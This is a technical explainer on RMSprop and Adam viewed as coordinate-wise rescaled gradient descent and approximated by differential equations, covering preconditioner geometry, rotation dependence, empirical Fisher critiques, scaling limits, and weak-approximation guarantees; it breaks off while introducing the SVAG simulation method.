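# RMSprop and Adam in continuous time: coordinate-wise rescaling as a changing geometry for training

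## The algorithms and what it means to call them a geometry

RMSprop and Adam are algorithms for training neural networks. A network has a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a loss L that measures how badly it fits the training data. Training lowers L by changing the parameters in many small steps. Gradient descent, the simplest method, moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss along that parameter. RMSprop and Adam first divide each slope by a running estimate of its usual size, so that parameters with large and small slopes move at similar speeds. Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton introduced RMSprop in 2012, and Kingma and Ba (2014) combined the idea with momentum in *Adam*. Adam and its close variant AdamW are now the standard way to train large language models.

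A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, and optimisers differ in which ones they reach. An optimiser's tendency to reach some settings rather than others is called its implicit bias. It matters because settings with the same training loss can perform very differently on new data. To work out the bias of RMSprop and Adam, researchers replace the sequence of steps with a differential equation, in which the parameters move continuously. They also treat the division by slope size as a change in what counts as a short or a long step.

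### The update rules

Let θᵢ stand for the i-th parameter and gᵢ for the slope of the loss along it. Computing the slope over all the training data is expensive, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then applies

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η gᵢ

with a single learning rate η for every coordinate. RMSprop stores one more number per coordinate, the second-moment average vᵢ:

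vᵢ ← β2 vᵢ + (1 − β2) gᵢ²

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η gᵢ / (√vᵢ + ε)

The stabiliser ε is a small constant that keeps the division finite when vᵢ is close to zero. Adam uses the same vᵢ and replaces the slope in the numerator with a momentum average mᵢ. At step k it computes

mᵢ ← β1 mᵢ + (1 − β1) gᵢ

m̂ᵢ = mᵢ / (1 − β1^k),  v̂ᵢ = vᵢ / (1 − β2^k)

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η m̂ᵢ / (√v̂ᵢ + ε)

Kingma and Ba recommended η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Theorists sometimes alter the algorithm's details. For example, in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) divide using the previous v, which does not include the current gradient. This simplifies the proofs and made little difference in their experiments.

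The hats mark the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, and in v the squared gradient from j steps ago has weight (1 − β2)β2^j. After k steps these weights add up to 1 − β2^k, less than one, so v underestimates the typical squared gradient until k is large. At the first step with β2 = 0.999, v is a thousandth of the squared gradient, and an uncorrected RMSprop step would be about 32 times η. Kingma and Ba found that leaving out the correction often made training diverge when β2 was close to 1. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that RMSprop usually omits the correction because its β2 is typically nearer 0.9.

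The same weights determine the memory length, which is about 1/(1 − β2) steps. For β2 = 0.999 that is 1,000 steps, and the latest 1,000 gradients carry 63% of the total weight. For β2 = 0.9 it is 10 steps, the same as for Adam's momentum average at its default setting.

What v measures depends on the noise. A batch gradient differs from the gradient over all the data, ∇L, by a random error with covariance matrix Σ. The typical size of this error in one coordinate, σ, shrinks like 1/√B as the batch size B grows. If the gradient changes slowly, vᵢ settles near (∇ᵢL)² + Σᵢᵢ, the squared mean plus the variance. This is an uncentred second moment, since nothing subtracts the mean before squaring. *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) proves an exact version for running averages: when β1 = β2, with matching starting values and no bias correction, v equals m² plus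 a running variance s. Adam's step, leaving out ε, is then

η m / √(m² + s)

In a signal-dominated coordinate, where m² is much larger than s, the step has size η regardless of the gradient's size. In a noise-dominated coordinate, the step is roughly ηm/√s, so it grows with the mean gradient and shrinks as the noise grows.

### Two steps with numbers

As an example, the loss L = ½(100x² + y²) is steep in x and shallow in y. Its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. RMSprop starts at x = 1, y = 1 and runs without noise or bias correction, with η = 0.1, β2 = 0.9, v initially zero and a negligible ε.

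| Step | Coordinate | Gradient | v | √v | Move | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x (steep) | 100 | 1,000 | 31.6 | −0.316 | 0.684 |
| 1 | y (shallow) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.316 | −0.316 | 0.684 |
| 2 | x (steep) | 68.4 | 1,368 | 37.0 | −0.185 | 0.499 |
| 2 | y (shallow) | 0.684 | 0.137 | 0.370 | −0.185 | 0.499 |

The two coordinates take equal steps because the division cancels the factor of 100 between their gradients. Gradient descent with the same η = 0.1 would move x from 1 to −9 and then to 81. With η = 0.01 it puts x at zero in one step but leaves y at 0.98 after two. Gradient descent with the smaller rate still reaches a lower loss after two steps, 0.48 against 12.6 with the rescaling, because nearly all the loss comes from x. After that it is slow, since y closes only 1% of the remaining distance at each step.

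On a quadratic loss, the gradient is curvature times distance from the minimum, so √v tracks that product, not curvature alone. If training starts instead at x = 0.1, y = 1, the curvatures are still 100 and 1, but the gradients are 10 and 1, so the entries of √v differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Both coordinates again move by 0.316. As a result, x overshoots the minimum, going from 0.1 to −0.216, and the loss rises from 1 to 2.57.

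### Steepest descent under a changing distance

Collect the denominators into a diagonal matrix P, the preconditioner, with entries Pᵢ = √vᵢ + ε (for Adam, √v̂ᵢ + ε). RMSprop then moves by −ηP⁻¹g. The textbook description of −g as the direction of steepest descent assumes ordinary Euclidean distance. Suppose that the squared length of a step d is Σᵢ Pᵢdᵢ² instead. To first order the step changes the loss by Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ, and the best trade of descent against length minimises

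Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ + (1/2η) Σᵢ Pᵢdᵢ²

Setting the derivative with respect to each dᵢ to zero gives gᵢ + Pᵢdᵢ/η = 0, so dᵢ = −ηgᵢ/Pᵢ, which is the RMSprop update. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for Adam, with m in place of g. In the first step of the table, P is 31.6 in x and 0.316 in y, so a move of 1 in x is as long as a move of 10 in y. The points at equal distance from the current position form an ellipse, narrow in the steep coordinate and wide in the shallow one.

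Any update whose every coordinate has the opposite sign to the gradient is steepest descent for some diagonal P, with Pᵢ = −ηgᵢ/dᵢ. This reading is therefore informative only if P stays nearly fixed while the parameters move, so that roughly the same geometry applies for many steps. A long memory keeps P nearly fixed, but with no memory (β1 = β2 = 0) Adam moves every coordinate by exactly η, in the direction opposite to its gradient. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) describes this sign descent as steepest descent when the length of a step is its largest coordinate, and quotes Tieleman and Hinton's description of RMSprop as "the mini-batch version of just using the sign of the gradient".

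*A Tale of Two Geometries* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates the two candidate geometries, a fixed one based on the largest coordinate and a moving family of ellipses. The largest coordinate of a step, squared, is the maximum of Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ² over all non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to one, so the fixed length is the largest of the elliptical lengths. But the convergence guarantees depend on different properties of the loss. For sign descent, the relevant constant is the loss's smoothness in the largest-coordinate length. For RMSprop without noise, it is the smallest possible sum of the entries of a diagonal matrix that bounds the Hessian from both sides everywhere. This second constant is never smaller than the first, and it can be larger by a factor of up to the number of parameters. However, the RMSprop guarantee matches, up to logarithmic factors, the one for the best fixed diagonal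 weighting, without requiring that weighting to be known in advance. Sign descent is therefore a useful simplification of Adam, but guarantees proved for one do not automatically hold for the other.

### A distance with a memory and with preferred axes

In differential geometry, a metric assigns each point of a space a way of measuring small steps. P is not a metric in this sense, because it depends on past gradients as well as the current parameters. Two runs that arrive at the same parameters with different past gradients have different values of v and move on in different directions. An equation for Adam therefore has to track θ, m and v together. √v can also rise much faster than it falls. With β2 = 0.999, a single gradient 100 times the usual size multiplies √v by about 3.3 in one step, but if the gradients in a coordinate nearly vanish, √v takes about 4,600 steps to fall tenfold.

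P is also peculiar in being diagonal in one particular set of axes, the individual parameters. SGD doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If R rotates the parameter space, the gradient of the rotated loss is R times the old gradient, so the whole path of SGD rotates too. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) gives the short proof. The argument fails when the gradient is squared coordinate by coordinate, because the result depends on whether squaring or rotation comes first. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees and then squaring gives (0.5, 0.5), while squaring first and then rotating gives (0.71, 0.71).

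The worked example shows how much the choice of axes can matter. Suppose RMSprop runs along axes turned by 45 degrees, with the same loss and the same starting point x = 1, y = 1. The gradient (100, 1) has components of about 71 and 70 along the new axes, so P is almost the same in both and the rescaling barely changes the step's direction. Measured in the original coordinates, the first step takes x to 0.553 and leaves y at 1. After two steps the position is about (0.33, 0.999), whereas the unrotated run had reached (0.50, 0.50).

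*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) points out that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not change how Adam behaves, and that replacing the separate vᵢ with one shared number restores full rotational symmetry. Singh also shows the effect in transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention scores depend on the query and key weight matrices only through a product, so rotating both matrices together leaves the network's function unchanged. Under gradient descent, copies of a network that differed only by such a rotation remained indistinguishable. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the relative distance between their products was 56%. Maes and colleagues found that random rotations slow Adam's training of transformers, so the standard axes work better than random ones, though other axes may be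 better still. *ARO* (2026) describes the optimiser SOAP as applying Adam-style division along axes computed from the gradients.

### Why P is neither the Hessian nor the Fisher matrix

Natural gradient descent is the best-known method with a principled choice of distance between parameter settings. It measures a step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after the step. Its P is the Fisher information matrix F, which is the gradient of the log-probability of a label times its own transpose, averaged over labels drawn from the model's predictions. For the usual regression and classification losses, F equals a standard approximation to the Hessian, so this method does use curvature.

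Adam has long been linked to natural gradient descent. Kingma and Ba themselves described v̂ as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix F. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) classes RMSprop and Adam among methods that use the diagonal of the "empirical" Fisher matrix, and *FAdam* (2024) calls Adam a natural gradient optimiser. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) disputes the connection and has the stronger argument on the main point.

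Keeping only the diagonal is the least contentious difference, since it is openly done to save memory. The choice of labels is a more serious problem. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the training labels where F uses the model's own predictions. In least-squares regression, each example then contributes in proportion to its squared error, so the matrix goes to zero as the fit becomes perfect, while F approaches the Hessian. In one of the regression tests that Kunstner and colleagues ran, the two matrices produced updates in almost opposite directions. Those tests used the full matrix without a square root, so they are stronger evidence against the interpretation than against Adam in practice. Using training labels also leaves v uncentred, because it includes the squared mean gradient, whereas F is a true covariance because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero under the model's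 own labels. And because v squares a batch average, its noise part shrinks as the batch grows, while F does not depend on batch size.

Kingma and Ba presented the square root as a more conservative form of adaptation, but it also removes the natural gradient's invariance to the units in which parameters are measured. If one parameter is measured in units that make its value c times larger, its gradient becomes c times smaller, and Pᵢ must become c² times smaller to keep the squared length Σᵢ Pᵢdᵢ² the same. Using F or v would satisfy this, but √v shrinks only by a factor of c, so changing units alters Adam's path. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind work by adapting to gradient noise, taking smaller steps where the noise is high. This fits the formula ηm/√(m² + s) better than any explanation based on curvature.

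### From steps to a differential equation

Continuous-time work on these algorithms starts from the equation for SGD. One SGD step consists of a systematic part, −η∇L, and a random part with mean zero and covariance η²Σ. Let each step take a time η, so that k steps take t = kη. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, match the two parts to the stochastic differential equation

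dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √η Σ(θ)^½ dW

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over a time dt are independent and Gaussian with variance dt. The first term is the drift, the average velocity. The second is the diffusion, which spreads repeated runs around that average. The factor √η makes the sizes agree: over a time η the Brownian increment has variance η, the squared coefficient supplies ηΣ, and their product is the η²Σ of a single SGD step.

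Li and colleagues prove that the equation is a weak approximation of SGD. Over a fixed stretch of time, and for smooth losses, averages of test functions such as the mean and variance of θ differ between SGD and the equation by at most a constant times η. A small correction to the drift reduces the error to order η². Individual paths cannot agree, because the random numbers in the equation are not those that picked the batches.

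*Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (Li, Tai and E, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, solves a simple case by hand. The loss is x², the average of two examples whose gradients are 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. With the corrected drift, the mean of x decays like e^(−2(1+η)t), while its variance rises from zero and levels off at η/(1 + η). For η = 0.005 and a start at x = 1, the standard deviation overtakes the mean after about 264 steps, and fluctuation then dominates descent. Averages over 5,000 simulated runs of SGD agreed with the formulas.

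An error proportional to η is a limited guarantee. Without the diffusion term, the equation becomes gradient flow, dθ = −∇L dt, which is also a weak approximation of SGD with an error of this order, because noise this small shifts averages only by that much. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) compares the leading error terms of gradient flow and two common SGD equations, since the order alone does not distinguish them. Gradient flow is also inaccurate when steps are large relative to the curvature. In a coordinate with curvature h, gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step. This factor is negative once h exceeds 1/η, and on a quadratic, gradient descent diverges once h exceeds 2/η. The flow multiplies the distance by e^(−ηh), which is always positive, so it cannot reproduce the oscillations that Regis and Chewi (2026) set out to model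 in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. For RMSprop and Adam, the noise needs different treatment, and the equations of Malladi and colleagues match k steps to a time of kη², whereas SGD's match them to kη.

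## How the differential equations are derived, and the choice of limit

Malladi and colleagues introduce their equations with a linear loss, where the slope is the same everywhere and RMSprop can be solved almost by hand. In one coordinate, let each batch gradient be ḡ + σz, where ḡ is the true slope and z is drawn afresh from a standard Gaussian at every step. As before, v settles near the squared mean plus the variance, here ḡ² + σ². It keeps fluctuating because it mostly reflects recent gradients. When noise dominates, the standard deviation of v is roughly √(1 − β2) times its mean, or about 3% of the mean for β2 = 0.999 and 32% for β2 = 0.9.

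If β2 is close to 1 and ε is negligible, v is nearly constant, and the mean step downhill has size

ηḡ / √(ḡ² + σ²)

The mean step is ηḡ/√(ḡ² + σ²), where ḡ is the mean gradient and σ is the standard deviation of its noise. For ḡ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.995η, which is nearly a sign step. For ḡ = 1 and σ = 10, it is 0.0995η, very close to ηḡ/σ. In the second case, the random part of each step has a standard deviation of about η, ten times the mean step. After k steps, the parameter has moved kηḡ/σ on average, with a standard deviation of about √k η. The average movement exceeds the standard deviation only after about (σ/ḡ)² steps, which is 100 steps here and 10,000 if σ is 100 times ḡ.

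Suppose that σ changes, for instance because the batch size does, and that the distribution of θ at the end of training should stay the same. These formulas then require both kη/σ and kη² to stay constant, so η must be proportional to 1/σ and k to 1/η². Malladi and colleagues therefore count each step as η² units of time.

### Three ways to let the learning rate shrink

A differential equation describes the limit in which the learning rate η goes to zero. RMSprop and Adam have other settings, and the limit depends on whether and how these change as η shrinks.

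The simplest choice leaves β1 and β2 alone. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, analyse it for full-batch training, with k steps taking a time t = kη. The memory of v, about 1/(1 − β2) steps, then lasts for a time of η/(1 − β2). As η shrinks, so does this time, and the gradient hardly changes within it. The averages then equal their current values, v = (∇L)² and m = ∇L, and RMSprop and Adam share the limit

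dθ/dt = −∇L / (|∇L| + ε)

coordinate by coordinate. Apart from ε, this is sign descent in continuous time. If the gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, the largest gap between the algorithm's path and this flow over any fixed stretch of time goes to zero. The result concerns single paths rather than averages, because full-batch training has no randomness.

In the sign flow, every coordinate moves at speed 1, whatever its curvature. In the earlier example, L = ½(100x² + y²) starting from x = 1, y = 1, both coordinates reach zero at t = 1. Ma and colleagues prove that the flow reaches the minimum in finite time whenever the squared length of the gradient is at least μ times the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum). The loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, which is at least the length of the gradient. The square root of the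 excess loss therefore falls at a rate of at least √μ/2 and reaches zero by time 2√(excess loss at the start / μ). This bound can be loose: in the example μ = 2, so the bound is about 10, while the actual time is 1. Ma and colleagues offer this result as a partial explanation of Adam's fast early progress.

The sign flow has lost all memory of past gradients. To keep it, 1 − β2 has to shrink with η. If 1 − β2 = aη, the memory of v lasts for a time of 1/a at every η, and RMSprop without noise becomes

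dθ = −∇L / (√v + ε) dt

dv = a((∇L)² − v) dt

Adam adds the equation dm = b(∇L − m) dt, with 1 − β1 = bη. *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) had already introduced a continuous-time Adam equation, whose coefficients change with time because of the bias correction. The correction factors 1 − β1^k and 1 − β2^k become 1 − e^(−bt) and 1 − e^(−at). Near t = 0, dividing by these factors exactly compensates for m and v being small, so Adam starts as sign descent for any a and b.

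Malladi and colleagues shrink 1 − β2 faster, in proportion to η², and count k steps as a time of kη². They also let the noise scale σ grow like 1/η. Since σ is proportional to 1/√B, the batch size B must shrink like η². A run with η = 0.001 and 256 examples per batch would reach a batch size of one at η = 0.0000625. Real mini-batches can't get any smaller, so beyond that point the limit is a mathematical construction in which the gradient estimates keep getting noisier.

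| Limit | Time taken by k steps | Batch size | What remains of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β2 | kη | fixed | nothing |
| 1 − β2 proportional to η | kη | fixed | v lags behind the gradient |
| 1 − β2 proportional to η² | kη² | proportional to η² | v lags behind the noise level |

The second and third rows are called the η limit and the η² limit below. An actual training run has only one η and one β2, so it does not belong to any of these limits. It is still possible to compute the constants that each limit treats as fixed. For η = 0.001 they are:

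| Averaging constant | Memory in steps | (1 − β)/η | (1 − β)/η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| β2 = 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| β1 = 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

The default β2 suits the η limit well, with a constant of 1. The η² limit needs a constant of 1,000 for v and 100,000 for m. A theorem about the limit still holds with such large constants, but its error bound depends on them and may be too loose to be useful at realistic step sizes. The constants also change if a schedule changes η during training. If η falls to 0.0001 while β2 stays at 0.999, the constant for v becomes 10 in the η limit and 100,000 in the η² limit.

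### Two sets of stochastic equations

Malladi and colleagues write the batch covariance as Σ = σ²S, where S is the covariance for a single example and σ = 1/√B. Because v grows without bound along with σ, they track u = v/σ² instead. Their equations for RMSprop are

dθ = −Q⁻¹(∇L dt + σ₀ S^½ dW)

du = c₂(diag(S) − u) dt

Q = σ₀√u + ε₀

where σ₀ = ση, ε₀ = εη and c₂ = (1 − β2)/η² stay constant as η shrinks. The matrix Q is diagonal and equals η times the preconditioner P. For Adam, with c₁ = (1 − β1)/η² and bias-correction factors γ₁ = 1 − e^(−c₁t) and γ₂ = 1 − e^(−c₂t), they have

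dθ = −(√γ₂/γ₁) Q⁻¹m dt

dm = c₁(∇L − m) dt + σ₀c₁ S^½ dW

du = c₂(diag(S) − u) dt

Q = σ₀√u + ε₀√γ₂

In Adam, noise enters θ only through m, so the path of θ is smoother than in RMSprop. The guarantee for Adam holds only from some positive time t₀, because the correction factors change abruptly during the first steps.

Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, work in the η limit. With ρ₂ = (1 − β2)/η and Σ the batch covariance itself, their equations for RMSprop are

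dθ = −P⁻¹(∇L dt + √η Σ^½ dW)

dv = ρ₂((∇L)² + diag(Σ) − v) dt

P = √v + ε

For Adam, with ρ₁ = (1 − β1)/η, ι₁ = 1 − e^(−ρ₁t) and ι₂ = 1 − e^(−ρ₂t), they are

dθ = −(√ι₂/ι₁) P⁻¹(m + ηρ₁(∇L − m)) dt

dm = ρ₁(∇L − m) dt + √η ρ₁ Σ^½ dW

dv = ρ₂((∇L)² + diag(Σ) − v) dt

P = √v + ε√ι₂

AdamW also shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, which adds a term proportional to −θ dt to the first line.

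The product ηρ₁ in the Adam equation equals 1 − β1, so the extra term accounts for the current gradient's share of m, which is 10% at the default setting. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues let ρ₁ grow like η^(−ζ), with ζ between 0 and 1, to stop this term from vanishing too quickly. The default ρ₁ = 100 at η = 0.001 fits ζ = 2/3, although a single pair of settings cannot determine an exponent.

The two sets of equations look less alike than they are because they use different units of time. Per step of RMSprop, both move θ by −ηP⁻¹∇L plus a random amount with covariance η²P⁻¹ΣP⁻¹. They differ only in the value that v approaches, which is diag(Σ) for Malladi and colleagues and (∇L)² + diag(Σ) for Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues. For the linear loss, leaving out the squared slope makes the coordinate move 0.5% too fast if the slope is a tenth of the noise, 41% too fast if the two are equal,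 and about ten times too fast if the slope is ten times the noise.

### The guarantee and the idea of its proof

Both papers prove that their equations are weak approximations, the kind of guarantee that Li and colleagues gave for SGD. Let x_k contain everything that the algorithm stores at step k: θ and v (or u), and for Adam also m. Let X_t be the solution of the equation, and let one step take a time τ. The approximation has order α if for every sufficiently smooth test function g that grows no faster than a polynomial there is a constant C with

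|E g(x_k) − E g(X_kτ)| ≤ C τ^α for every k up to T/τ

C may depend on g and on the time horizon T, but not on τ. In the η² limit, τ = η², so an order-1 guarantee bounds the error by a constant multiple of η².

The horizon T also depends on the limit. At η = 0.001, a run of 100,000 steps lasts a time of 100 in the η limit and 0.1 in the η² limit. C can grow quickly with T. For example, Malladi and colleagues use a bound on the size of the stored quantities that grows by a factor of 1 + cτ at every step, and so grows like e^(cT).

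The proof first compares one step of the algorithm with the equation run for a time τ from the same point. The means of the changes, and of their products in pairs and triples, must agree up to errors of order τ². The proof then extends the comparison to many steps using processes that follow the algorithm for j steps and the equation from then on. Raising j by one replaces one equation step with an algorithm step, which shifts the final average by order τ². Going from the equation alone to the algorithm alone takes T/τ replacements, so the total error is of order τ. The coefficients must be smooth, since otherwise a small difference at one step could grow into a large one later.

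The one-step calculation shows why the two sets of equations differ. In the η² limit, RMSprop changes θ by −η²Q⁻¹(∇L + σz), where z has covariance S. This change has mean −η²Q⁻¹∇L and covariance η²σ₀²Q⁻¹SQ⁻¹. Both are of order τ, so the equation has to reproduce them. The change in u is c₂η²((∇L/σ + z)² − u). Since 1/σ equals η/σ₀, the squared gradient contributes c₂η⁴(∇L)²/σ₀² to the mean, which is of order τ² and therefore negligible. The variance of the change in u is also of order η⁴, so u has no Brownian term.

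In the η limit, where τ = η, the squared gradient instead has to stay in the mean change in v, which is ρ₂η((∇L)² + diag(Σ) − v). The covariance of the step in θ is η²P⁻¹ΣP⁻¹, which is of order τ², so it could be left out of an order-1 proof. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues keep it in their term √η Σ^½ dW.

Malladi and colleagues assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate, that the square root of the covariance is bounded, and that both are smooth. The smoothness assumption excludes networks with kinked activation functions such as ReLU. The noise may be non-Gaussian, but its moments must be bounded, which rules out heavy tails, and its skewness must be at most of order 1/σ. Without the skewness condition, the products of triples would be of order η³, which is too large for the proof. Dividing by √u also causes difficulty because the slope of 1/√u is unbounded near zero. However,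 u cannot fall faster than e^(−c₂t), so if it starts positive, it stays above a known floor up to time T. They can therefore change the formula below that floor without affecting the solution.

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues describe their assumptions as weaker, and they do avoid requiring large noise. But they keep the (∇L)² term, and their proof requires it to grow at most linearly. They ensure this by assuming bounded gradients, which even a quadratic loss doesn't have, or by smoothing the coefficients on a large bounded region. Their results about behaviour at convergence avoid this problem because the gradient is small there.

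### Does the noise have to dominate?

Malladi and colleagues argue that no stochastic equation can approximate RMSprop when the signal dominates. On the linear loss, θ would then move by kη on average after k steps, with a variance of kη²σ²/ḡ². Keeping both fixed while σ varies requires ησ² to be constant. (The paper has ησ, but the conclusion is the same.) As η goes to zero, σ must grow without bound and eventually exceed ḡ, which contradicts the premise.

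They also checked whether noise dominates in practice by training the image classifiers ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It did with small batches, but with larger ones it dominated only towards the end of training. These measurements compare totals over all parameters, so the signal may have dominated in some coordinates even when noise dominated the total. The Adam runs also used β1 = 0.999 instead of the usual 0.9.

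Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues reject the requirement. Their equations reduce to those of Malladi and colleagues when (∇L)² is of order η and ρ₁ stays bounded, and they conclude that the older equations are accurate mainly near minima. This seems too narrow, because accuracy depends on the ratio of gradient to noise, and with small batches that ratio can be low long before training approaches a minimum. Their complaint about β1 is stronger, given the constant of 100,000 in the table above.

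The two groups also mean different things when they say an equation exists. Malladi and colleagues look for a single equation whose coefficients stay fixed as η shrinks, so that it can describe runs with different batch sizes. The equation of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues contains √η, so it changes with η, and its noise fades as η goes to zero. In the signal-dominated case, the linear-loss argument rules out the first kind of equation but not the second.

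Callisti, Romito and Triggiano (2025), in *Effective Continuous Equations for Adaptive SGD*, place both limits in a family with one parameter, c, between 0 and 1. They set 1 − β2 proportional to η^(1+c) and the batch size proportional to η^(2c), and each step advances time by η^(1+c). Setting c = 0 gives the η limit, and c = 1 gives the η² limit. They derive these exponents by requiring that the memory and the gradient term in θ both remain in the limit, that squared gradients still contribute to v, that the noise has some effect, and that no term diverges.

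The range of c follows from how the noise and the squared gradient scale with η. In a noisy coordinate, the random part of each step has size η, because dividing by √v removes σ. A unit of time contains about η^(−1−c) steps, so the variance that builds up in it is about η² × η^(−1−c) = η^(1−c). As η goes to zero, this variance vanishes for c below 1, stays constant at c = 1 and diverges for c above 1. The squared gradient's share of v is of order η^(2c), which vanishes unless c = 0. So no member of the family keeps both the Brownian term in θ and the squared gradient in v at first order.

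At c = 0, the first-order RMSprop equations of Callisti and colleagues are

dθ = −∇L / (√v + ε) dt

dv = λ((∇L)² + diag(Σ) − v) dt

where λ = (1 − β2)/η. They have no Brownian term, although noise still slows θ down through diag(Σ). These equations have the same order-1 guarantee as the version with √η Σ^½ dW, just as gradient flow has the same guarantee as the SGD equation. The guarantee is therefore no evidence for the noise term, and doubling that term would not break it either. Callisti and colleagues illustrate the point with dx = x dt + √η dW, which is an order-1 approximation of the entirely deterministic dx = x dt.

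This limits what such theorems can support in discussions of implicit bias. Any argument from the η-limit equation that noise steers training towards certain solutions relies on a term that the order-1 theorem does not justify. The theorem also covers only a fixed time T, and the slow drift along the minimiser manifold takes longer. In the η² limit, the guarantee requires the noise term, but its order is the same with or without (∇L)². Simulations are needed to determine which equation is more accurate at a realistic η, and those run by Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues favour their own equation.

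### Randomness in v at second order

Callisti and colleagues also derive equations of order 2, whose error is proportional to τ². In the η limit, their RMSprop equation has the same leading noise term in θ as that of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues. This result supports the term, which the order-1 theorem does not. Their equation also has noise in v, because squaring a batch gradient gives the squared slope, a cross term equal to twice the slope times the noise, and the squared noise. Through the cross term, the Brownian motion that drives θ also drives v, most strongly where the slope is large. The squared noise adds a second, independent Brownian motion.

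This independence is surprising, since both come from the same random batches and a number determines its square. Callisti and colleagues explain it with a one-parameter model that has zero slope. The noise at each step is ξ, with mean 0, variance 1 and no skewness. θ responds to ξ and v responds to ξ² − 1, and these are uncorrelated because their average product is E[ξ³] − E[ξ] = 0. Over many steps the sums of each become jointly Gaussian, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. If the noise is skewed, v shares part of its randomness with θ, but the total randomness in v stays the same.

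The extra noise reproduces the fluctuations of v in the linear example, which are 3% for β2 = 0.999 and 32% for β2 = 0.9. It also allows v to become negative, which cannot happen in the algorithm and leaves √v undefined. Zero is about three standard deviations below the mean for β2 = 0.9 and more than 30 for β2 = 0.999. Callisti and colleagues deal with this by altering the square root near zero, at values the algorithm never reaches. More seriously, their order-2 theorem for RMSprop requires an invertible noise covariance. They acknowledge that this condition fails in networks with more parameters than training examples. They tested the predicted error rates on a quadratic loss with six parameters.

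### Where Adam comes to rest when β2 is fixed

The fluctuations of v vanish as β2 approaches 1, but if β2 stays fixed and the gradients are noisy, the fluctuations persist however small η becomes. The limit is still deterministic, because θ barely moves while m and v take many random values. In this limit, the velocity of θ is the average of −m/(√v + ε) at the current θ. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) calls this average the Adam vector field. It proves that Adam stays close to the corresponding differential equation and converges to points where the field is zero. These are typically not critical points of the loss, where ∇L = 0.

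A small example is the average of ½(θ − a)² over three data points, a = 0, 0 and 3, with one data point per batch. This loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 1. With β1 = β2 = 0, Adam is sign descent, so it settles around the median, θ = 0. With β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.9 it settles near 0.95, and with the default β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 it settles near 0.9995. The rare, large gradient from a = 3 raises v in the same step that it enters the numerator, which reduces its influence.

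To leading order, the displacement is proportional to 1 − β2 and to the third moment of the noise, and it falls as 1/B with batch size B. The displacement is zero if the noise at a critical point is symmetric, because a sequence of gradients and its negative are then equally likely and give opposite m but the same v, so m/(√v + ε) averages to zero. For asymmetric noise, *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) proves that a resting point exists when batches are large enough.

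*Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) proves that trajectories of its continuous-time Adam equation converge to critical points. The two results are compatible because 1 − β2 shrinks with η in the η limit, and the displacement shrinks with it. The version of RMSprop that Malladi and colleagues analyse has no such displacement even at fixed β2, because it divides by the previous v. That v is independent of the current batch, so the mean step is zero exactly where the mean gradient is zero. In Adam, dividing by the previous v removes only about a tenth of the displacement at β1 = 0.9, because m and v still share the older gradients.

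## Tests of the equations: simulation and changes of batch size

The guarantees for these equations contain an unknown constant, so we can't tell from them how much Adam and its equation differ at a practical learning rate such as 0.001. To check, some researchers simulate the equation and compare the result with the algorithm's. Others change the batch size, adjust the other settings to keep the equation the same, and see whether training also stays the same.

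### Simulating the equation with noisier gradients

The standard way to simulate a stochastic differential equation is the Euler–Maruyama method. For each short time interval of length Δt, it adds the drift times Δt, plus the diffusion coefficient times a Gaussian random number with variance Δt. For a neural network, every interval requires the gradient over the whole training set and the square root of the noise covariance matrix, which has 625 trillion entries if the network has 25 million parameters. Running the algorithm itself with ever smaller η and batch size would also approach the limit, but a batch must contain at least one example.

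A method called SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient) avoids both obstacles. Li, Malladi and Arora devised it for SGD in 2021, and Malladi and colleagues adapted it to RMSprop and Adam. Each SVAG step takes two independent batch gradients, g₁ and g₂, and combines them into

ĝ = ½(1 − √(2ℓ² − 1)) g₁ + ½(1 + √(2ℓ² − 1)) g₂

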